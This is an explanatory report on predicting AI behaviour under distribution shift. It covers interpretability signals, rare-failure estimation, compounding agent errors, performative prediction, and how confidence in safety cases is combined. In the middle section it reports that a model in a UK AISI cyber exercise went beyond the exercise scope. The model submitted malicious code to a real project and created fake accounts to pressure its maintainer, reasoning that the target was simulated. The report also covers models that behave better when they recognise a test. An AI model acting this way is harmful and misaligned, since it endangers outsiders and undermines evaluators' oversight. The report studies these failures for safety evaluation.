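The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced all attention in the bracket models to be uniform, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less, but models with another type followed it more. In the question models, a similar intervention on the relevant heads changed almost nothing. A head can therefore help predict which rule a model follows without being part of how the model applies it. But Li and colleagues learned what the heads predicted by studying many models trained in similar ways, which a hospital buying one product does not have.

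### Larger language models

For an individual language model, features that affect the answer seem to be better evidence. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted which of a model's answers would be correct, mainly studying Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One task asked whether a price lay between two limits. The researchers located the activations that held an intermediate result, such as whether the price was above the lower limit. They then copied those activations from a new prompt into familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the new prompt's intermediate result implied they should, the researchers predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

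The transplant method was the best on eight of ten shifted tests. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's confidence. It did worse where they knew only part of the mechanism. On longer prompts in a test of whether a model withholds knowledge about Harry Potter, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.93 for confidence.

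de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The median model solved 87% of problems written in digits, such as 44 + 22, but only 36% of the same problems in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each internal unit affected its choice between the answers to 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They called the top 1% of units its circuit for arithmetic in digits.

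Models whose circuit for English words overlapped more with their circuit for digits were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. On individual problems, the answer was almost always wrong when the digit circuit was barely active, but could be right or wrong when it was active. A simpler measure, how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, was often more informative. In one 8-billion-parameter model, it accounted for 20% of the variation in correctness in Spanish, compared with 5% for circuit activity.

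Both methods need prompts from the new setting, but not the correct answers. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no data from the new setting but requires training data from several other settings. It extracts the circuit that an image classifier uses for each class of object in each of these settings. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different settings, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

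Across 48 classifiers for photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on a held-out style was 0.88. For ordinary accuracy on the training styles, the correlation was 0.73. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes correct with enough settings if more accurate models always have higher average scores. They checked this assumption on their benchmarks but did not prove it. An evaluator with scans from only the first hospital could not calculate the score.

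### Estimating unlikely outputs from activations

Activations might also help predict failures too rare to appear in tests. Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from the riskiest test prompts, while an activation-based method estimates how often the internal conditions for a failure will occur together. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared activation-based and search-based methods on models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's highest-ranked output, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and the researchers found the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs.

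Two of the methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely and then used importance sampling. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the activations for each input into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part. A fourth fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

To see why recombination helps, suppose the output occurs only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high in one input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten have a high first part and ten have a high second part, but probably none has both high. Recombining them gives 100 million pairs, of which about 100 have both high, so the estimate is one in a million. This assumes that the two parts are independent. If the second part is high in one in 100 of the cases where the first part is high, the true probability is ten times the estimate,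 and the 10,000 inputs would usually contain no sign of this dependence.

Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination, and the bell-curve method barely improved on a constant guess. However, partly because the methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods without this adjustment and added a new method. The new method divides a rare event into stages and estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before. For example, six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give an overall chance of one in a million. The method samples artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so it doesn't have to find an actual input that produces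 the output.

The best method depended on how overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, the new method beat the others on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and returned zero, which is the most dangerous error for a safety evaluator.

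A model can sometimes produce an output even when a search finds no input that leads to it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so well that finding an input for a chosen output is infeasible. Treating the output as random still gives a good estimate of its probability. This is a reason to keep working on activation-based methods, even though searching did better in their experiments.

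All these methods need a specified distribution of inputs. A low failure rate under that distribution would not limit the rate in use, even if the distribution included every possible prompt. The experiments covered only single-token outputs from very small models, and their inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random hexadecimal characters, rather than real conversations. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence and say the estimates do not certify a model as safe.

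### When the explanation itself has to generalise

Researchers check an explanation of a model on inputs they have, so the explanation may fail on new inputs, just as the model may. In the bracket experiment, a quarter of the attention heads of one type consistently favoured the opposite positions on the new strings. Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have used that rule in training, because it would have misclassified half of the strings they had to reject. An accurate account of how they handled the training strings could therefore have missed that rule.

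Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on a set of examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that a faithful circuit can combine separate mechanisms for different examples, so in a new setting the model could rely mostly on one that works badly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated the search for circuits on sets of images that differed from the original set. Its method, which leaves out unstable units, usually found more consistent circuits than earlier methods, but on one set the overlap with the original circuits varied greatly between classes.

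Two explanations can also fit the same internal evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that may respond to gender directly or use a person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations can hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and only testing them on new inputs where their predictions differ can decide between them. The hospital has the same problem with the stamped scans, because the shadow and the mark always occur together. A probe for the shadow may be detecting the mark instead. The evaluator could separate the two by erasing the marks from some scans, but could then compare both networks' answers on the edited scans without using a probe.

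Even so, examining a network's mechanism can eliminate rules that are consistent with its behaviour. If an analysis of network A's weights proved that the corner of the scan with the mark could not affect its answer, the evaluator could reject the "mark" rule for every possible scan, including kinds that nobody had collected, whereas testing could show only that the mark had no effect on the scans tested. None of the experiments above proves anything like this for a large model, but the arithmetic results suggest that finding a mechanism absent may be more informative than finding it present.

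Ruling out a rule establishes how the model will answer, but not whether its answers are right. Although the shadow model has no hidden mechanism, studying it cannot show whether its error rate at the new hospital is 15% or 17.9%, because the rate depends on the patients there.

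## When the system changes its own inputs or recognises a test

The methods so far take the target distribution as given. They assume that the new hospital's patients and diagnoses would be the same whether or not the hospital used the model. This assumption fails when people act on the predictions, and when a system acts in several steps, because each action affects the situation it faces next. A system may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. In all these cases, some of the data the evaluator needs exists only once the system is in use.

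### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied systems that learn by copying an expert, such as a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings mostly show a car in the middle of the road. If the program steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge, where the program has few examples to copy and is more likely to make another mistake.

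Suppose the program chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that over T steps, the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the program could make its first mistake at any of T steps, each with an average probability of ε, and that mistake can raise the penalty on at most T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the limit would be Tε.

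With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100. The T²ε limit is uninformative here because it allows all 100 steps to be wrong. The table shows the average number of wrong steps under different assumptions about what a mistake does.

| Effect of a mistake | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils only its own step | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spoils every step until the next mistake | 0.5 | 29 |
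| Spoils every later step | 0.5 | 37 |
| Ross and Bagnell's limit, T²ε | 1 | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The formula applies to a program that must alternate between writing 0 and 1 and looks only at the last digit it wrote. If the program repeats a digit by mistake, that digit and every one after it are wrong until it repeats a digit again.

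Ross and colleagues also give a limit of uTε for cases where recovery is possible, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the limit for a 1% error rate over 100 steps is 3 instead of 100. This ε is the error rate in the situations that the system itself reaches, which an evaluator can't measure by testing it on isolated steps from an expert's recordings. Their training method, DAgger, covers these situations by letting the system act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and retraining it on all the answers collected so far.

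### Compounding errors in language-model agents

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents. For software engineering and computer use, they had a correct-or-incorrect label for every step. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in one field and 5.3% in the other. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%.

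If the chance of error depended only on the previous step, these rates would give about 5 and 11 wrong steps in a run of 100. The counts would be 3 and 5 if mistakes had no after-effects, and 69 and 82 if every step after the first mistake were also wrong. So errors compound, but the number of wrong steps would grow roughly in proportion to the length of the run, far more slowly than the T² limit.

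A sensible step after a mistake may still come too late to save the task. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software-engineering agents often missed their own errors but recovered because the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents were more likely to notice an error and remain stuck. How well an agent recovers in one environment may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it recovers in another.

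Part of the jump after a wrong step may arise because runs differ in agent ability and task difficulty. Weak agents on hard tasks make many mistakes, so a wrong step is also a sign that the run was likely to contain others. Experiments can separate this from the effect of the wrong step itself. In one described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave a model the knowledge and plans it needed, then put wrong answers into the record of its earlier work, and its later accuracy fell. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates from a manual review that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern, though it warns that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

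*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also uses a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 1% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a 5% chance of recovering. Then 65% of runs will not have failed after 100 steps. Raising the chance of recovery to 45% increases this to 91%, even though the chance of contamination stays at 1%.

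Researchers have also tried to use success rates on tasks of different lengths to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would need. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

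Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot establish a decline. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average success rate is 63% for ten-minute tasks, 47% for 20-minute tasks and 39% for 30-minute tasks. From these rates, 37% of runs appear to fail in the first ten minutes, 25% of those remaining in the next ten and 17% of those remaining in the last ten, although the risk within every task is constant. The apparent risk falls because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes. A different mix of tasks could hide a rising risk.

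Zhao then measured the effect of length directly by giving two language models two versions of the same problem, one with twice as many steps as the other. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the steps common to both versions was lower in the longer one. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. A developer who measures errors per step on short tasks may therefore underestimate the error rate on long tasks, even before mistakes compound. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the bad ones.

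### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. They write D(θ) for the data distribution that arises when people use a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training minimises error on a fixed distribution. The evaluator wants to know the error of θ on D(θ), but the training data were collected when nobody was using θ.

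Suppose a model predicts the risk that a certain kind of patient will deteriorate. Without a warning, 60% of these patients do. The higher the predicted risk, the more closely doctors watch them and the earlier they treat them, so the actual risk falls by half a point for every point of predicted risk:

actual risk = 60% − 0.5 × predicted risk

The vendor trains the first version on old records and each later version on outcomes recorded while the previous one was in use.

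| Version | Predicted risk | Actual risk once doctors respond |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 45% |
| Third | 45% | 37.5% |
| Fourth | 37.5% | 41.25% |

The first version matches the old records perfectly, but its predictions are 30 points too high in use. It is still the most useful of the four, because it halves the number of patients who deteriorate. If the hospital judged the versions only by their accuracy in use, it would replace this one with a version that leads to more harm.

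The predictions eventually settle at 40%, where the actual risk is also 40%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data distribution changes little enough in response to the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. In this example, the actual risk has to change by less than one point for each point of change in the predicted risk. If it changed by more, each new version would overshoot by more than the last.

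A stable model does not always have the lowest error in use. If error is measured as the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a patient who deteriorates and 0 otherwise), a prediction of 42.5% does slightly better than the stable prediction of 40%. The higher prediction exaggerates the risk, but the extra treatment it prompts makes patients' outcomes easier to predict.

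A hospital cannot tell from old records how strongly doctors will respond to the predictions. It also cannot tell from a silent test, in which the model runs but nobody sees its predictions, as in the tests of the first Epic sepsis model at four health systems. The hospital could measure the response by showing the predictions in a random half of its wards, but this would only measure how doctors respond during the trial. If they later learn to ignore the warnings, the distribution will change again.

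### Behaviour in a situation that looks like a test

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.5%, while the rate in real use could be 10%. More tests of the same kind would only make the 0.5% estimate more precise. The tests overlap little with real use because they contain hardly any situations that the model takes to be real. OpenAI's measurements with replayed conversations suggest that realistic simulation can reduce this problem.

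A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it thought they could hurt someone. Evaluators therefore have to distinguish between a model that believes its surroundings are simulated and one that believes someone is checking its conduct.

Both beliefs mattered in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.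 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It had described the maintainer as a simulated character. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

### Telling the model that the target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this false belief explained the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. A simulator without internet access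 responded to the model's actions. The researchers let some copies of the model continue the task and asked others direct questions about it.

With about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs, meaning that it prepared, attempted or completed an attack. The formula used for a run without failures gives a rate of at least 89% in these conditions, with 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. This instruction changed the model's behaviour when facts about the target had not, so the model had evidently processed the summary.

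Five other models frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. Still, the result is a reason not to use a model's answers about a situation to predict what it will do there.

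The answers contained many bad arguments. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated an instruction file for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a likely form of motivated reasoning.

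The experiment is good evidence that missing information about the target did not cause the attack to continue. It is weaker evidence about what the model believed, because different copies answered the questions and carried out the task, and a copy carrying out the task may have rejected the clarifications. Each run began with an attack already under way, so the results do not show how often Mythos 5 would start one. In ordinary use, limits on a task would usually come from the user or developer, and a model might give those more weight than a line in its own summary.

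### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
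| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also said far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better intentions, or they may be better at recognising this kind of test, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which is right.

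If Mythos 5.1 were otherwise just like Mythos 5, recognising the test would have to prevent about 199 of every 200 attacks to account for the whole difference. That is possible, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, but a mixture of recognition and other differences between the models seems more plausible. An evaluator could learn more by keeping the model the same and changing only the signs that it is in a test. If the attack rate rose when those signs were removed, recognition would account for at least part of the good result.

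A low attack rate may also have nothing to do with good intentions. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, the main reason each gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles, so all three might attack more often where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. It was right, but the attacks were still outside the task it had been given.

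Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation. They cite a case in which Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and OpenAI's finding that models expressed beliefs of this kind in 0.76% of real use inside the company. If a model sometimes mistakes real use for a simulation, the way it behaves when it believes it is in a simulation is part of how it behaves in real use.

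### Safety failures as failures under distribution shift

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many AI safety failures result from distribution shift. Developers presumably would not release a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. Plaut applies this even to a system that behaves well only under supervision, because whatever its goal, its good behaviour fails to carry over to unsupervised situations.

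Plaut acknowledges several exceptions. A fault may have been present in training but too rare for anyone to find, or the developer may have found it and accepted it. Several systems may cause harm together even if each behaves safely alone. Privacy problems also seem largely unrelated to distribution shift.

A further objection is that training and use always differ in some way, so blaming a failure on that shift explains little unless someone can say which difference mattered. In the AISI investigation, for example, one possibility is that Mythos 5's safety training carried over well to direct questions and badly to long, difficult tasks, which would fit Plaut's account. But the researchers also suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task. If so, the fault was already present in training, and testing in more varied settings would reveal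 it without removing its cause.

Plaut thinks developers cannot prevent distribution shift by training on everything, because the world keeps changing. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase matters. Plaut therefore wants systems to notice when a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain and ask for help, or at least do something safe until help arrives. He acknowledges that a system with bad goals could avoid asking. He proposes using the approach during training, before such goals develop, rather than to catch them later.

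Noticing the shift has proved difficult even in a video game. Plaut and his collaborators studied the CoinRun agent, which had learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and let it hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer it went without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. An agent that did damage on the way might ask for help too late.

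## Combining the evidence into one probability

Most of the estimates so far depend on an assumption that the evaluator can't fully check. For example, the shadow model meets the 16% limit if the change at the new hospital is a label shift. The hospital wants to know how likely the model is to meet the limit, so the evaluator also has to estimate how likely the assumption is to be true.

### Adding the doubt about the assumption

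Call the assumption A. By the rules of probability,

P(limit missed) = P(missed if A is true) × P(A) + P(missed if A is false) × P(not A)

No probability exceeds 1, so

P(limit missed) ≤ P(missed if A is true) + P(not A)

Suppose the evaluator is 80% sure that the change in setting is a label shift. Because the estimates come from samples, the evaluator also allows a 10% chance that the error rate exceeds the 16% limit even under label shift. The chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 10% + 20% = 30%. The full equation gives 28% if the model is certain to exceed the limit without label shift, and 18% if it has a 50% chance of doing so. More scans could reduce the 10% chance, but would do little to reduce the 20% chance that the change is not a label shift.

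The 10% has to be a probability for this particular model, not a confidence level, so it depends partly on what the evaluator believed before the test.

### Why the doubt dominates when failures must be rare

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, consider an expert who will state only one belief: that a system's failure rate is at most y, with doubt x. They calculate the highest probability of failure on a random use that fits this belief. In the worst case, the failure rate is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and the system always fails with probability x. The probability of failure is then

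y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 95% confident that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1%, the probability of failure could still be as high as about 5.1%, because in the worst case the model always fails if the expert is wrong. Lowering the claimed failure rate to one in a million, with the same confidence, would only reduce this to about 5%. For a claimed failure rate of at most one in 10,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident to ensure that the probability of failure is at most one in 1,000.

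The main example is the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The target for its protection software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system. The formula shows that being fairly confident of the stricter figure does not come close to justifying certainty about the weaker one, although people seemed to reason that way at one stage.

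*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a parallel argument about catastrophes. Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals.

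A safety analysis for a particle collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found that the analysis had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody would be left to observe its destruction.

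A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The possibility matters more at the new hospital, where an evaluator who assumes covariate shift predicts that the model will fail to meet the limit. Doubt about that assumption should raise the evaluator's probability that the model will succeed.

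The two calculations differ in the error rate they assume if the argument fails. Bishop and colleagues' bound assumes 100%, which is often too pessimistic. If the evaluator is 80% sure that the error rate at the new hospital is at most 15%, their bound on the chance of misdiagnosing the next patient is 32%. Raising the evaluator's confidence to 90% lowers the bound to 23.5%. If confidence stays at 80% but the evaluator can show that the error rate would be at most 33% even if the label-shift assumption were false, the bound falls to 18.6%. Limiting the error rate in case an assumption is false can therefore help more than halving the probability that it is false.

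### What failure-free use adds

The bound falls quickly once the system has worked without failure. The table is for an expert who is 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%.

| Uses without a failure | Upper bound on the probability that the next use fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% |
| 1 | 1.33% |
| 10 | 0.23% |
| 50 | 0.088% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% |

A system that always fails would fail on its first use, so the worst case becomes much milder after a few successes. But the bound never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has not said how far below that the failure rate might be. If the expert also believed there was a 50% chance that the system had no faults, 1,000 uses without a failure would lower the bound to 0.019%. That belief might be reasonable for a very simple device, but not for a diagnostic model with a 12% error rate.

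The uses have to be a random sample of real use, and someone has to notice every failure. Success with the first hospital's patients therefore can't remove the doubt about the new hospital. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic in the worst case. They show how to include doubt about independence in the calculation.

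*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the same idea to decide how fast to expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If an operator is initially 92% sure that the vehicles have no dangerous design faults, any amount of driving without a mishap justifies 95% confidence that the next five times as much driving will also be free of mishaps. With an initial confidence of 82%, it justifies the same confidence for only an equal amount of further driving, and with 50%, for a fifth as much. A growing fleet does this further driving sooner. In the 92% case, if vehicles join at a constant rate, one year without a mishap covers about the next year and a half, compared with five years for a fleet of fixed size. The argument also requires the vehicles and their operating conditions to stay the same, and it no longer applies after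 a single mishap.

One objection is that somebody has to accept the risk of the first uses before any of this evidence exists. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, a 2022 talk on self-driving vehicles, argues that relying on early driving without mishaps exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases has the same problem. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini themselves describe the decision to start as a gamble that depends on prior confidence. Their calculation shows how large the gamble is, but not whether the people exposed to it should have to accept it. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by running the model without showing doctors its output while they diagnose patients as usual, although this does not show how they would respond to that output.

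Developers usually repair the fault after a failure and may want to restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing.

### Carrying a good record to a new environment

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends this approach to a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The goal is to show that the car will fail in at most one scenario in 1,000 in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in winter, and 80% confident that the same is true in summer. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because adverse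 scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the calculated confidence is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios can replace an estimated 120 summer ones, and the benefit should level off as more are added.

Those percentages look too high for worst cases. An assessor could satisfy all three conditions by giving an 80% chance to a summer failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance to one just above one in 1,000. After the 200 summer scenarios, this assessor would be only 82.7% confident. A similar worst case that includes the winter record gives 84.7%, so the 1,000 winter scenarios add at most about two percentage points. The assessor also needs more than the share of adverse scenarios to support the belief that summer is no worse, because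 the car might handle some kinds of scenario worse in summer.

### Where a probability for the assumption could come from

The most direct way to estimate the probability that an assumption will hold is to look at its record on similar shifts. Suppose label-shift weighting correctly predicted whether a model would meet its limit at all of ten earlier hospitals. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an evaluator with no other information should give it a probability of 11/12, or 92%, of being right at the next one. But the earlier cases have to be similar. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound held for 99% of ordinary models and 75% of models with domain-adversarial training, so an evaluator who used the record for ordinary models to judge a domain-adversarial one would put the chance of failure at 1% instead of 25%.

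Partial checks can then raise or lower the probability. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for arguing that a system is safe, recommends considering whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. Suppose the evaluator gives label shift and covariate shift a 45% chance each and all other explanations a combined 10%. Doctors then examine 40 randomly chosen patients with shadows and find that 34 are ill. This result is about 24 times as likely under label shift as under covariate shift. If every count from 0 to 40 is equally likely under the other explanations, the probability of label shift rises to 92%.

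The starting percentages and the 10% for "everything else" still come from judgement. Some safety standards cast doubt on such numbers. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, quotes an American military standard that says the probability of a software function failing "cannot be based on historical data". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), however, argues that decision-makers have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities when they can't avoid a choice. An evaluator can at least show how much the judgement affects the result. If the probability of label shift could be from 70% to 90%, the 30% bound at the start of this section becomes a range from 20% to 40%.

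In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried using language models as a panel of experts and averaged their estimates over ten runs. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the models could make the same mistake every time.

### When several methods agree

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. At the new hospital, importance weighting by inputs and averaging the model's confidence both give an error rate of 17.9%, but both methods assume covariate shift, so their agreement doesn't support that assumption.

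Suppose three methods each predict that a model will meet its limit, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time. But if half of each method's 10% comes from an assumption they all share, all three are wrong about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. A fourth method with the same assumption would barely lower the 5%.

Ord and colleagues cite a later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider as an example of better support. Physicists first argued that any black holes it produced would quickly decay. They then argued that stable black holes would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and finally that any that did would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers cases where the earlier ones fail, although a mistake in the underlying physics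 could affect more than one. For the hospital, a few confirmed diagnoses would be a better addition to label-shift weighting than another method that uses only unlabelled scans.

### Safety cases for AI systems

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones, so doubts about the smaller claims carry over to the main one. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a published safety case template for cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five more to revise the safety case, and another to shut the model down.

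With illustrative probabilities, adding the doubts about these three claims and four supporting ones gave a lower bound of zero for the main claim, while multiplying the probabilities gave 20%. For 95% confidence in this fragment alone, each of the seven claims would need a probability of about 99.3%. Adding the doubts is valid however the claims depend on one another, but multiplying requires them to be independent, and Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget might be behind all three steps. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because each additional uncertain claim lowers the result.

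In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. The developers argue that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and that tests show the model lacks these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the safety case included no assessment of confidence in its main claim and no figures for the remaining risks (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They judged that the tests moderately supported claims about the test tasks but only weakly supported claims about the model's abilities in deployment.

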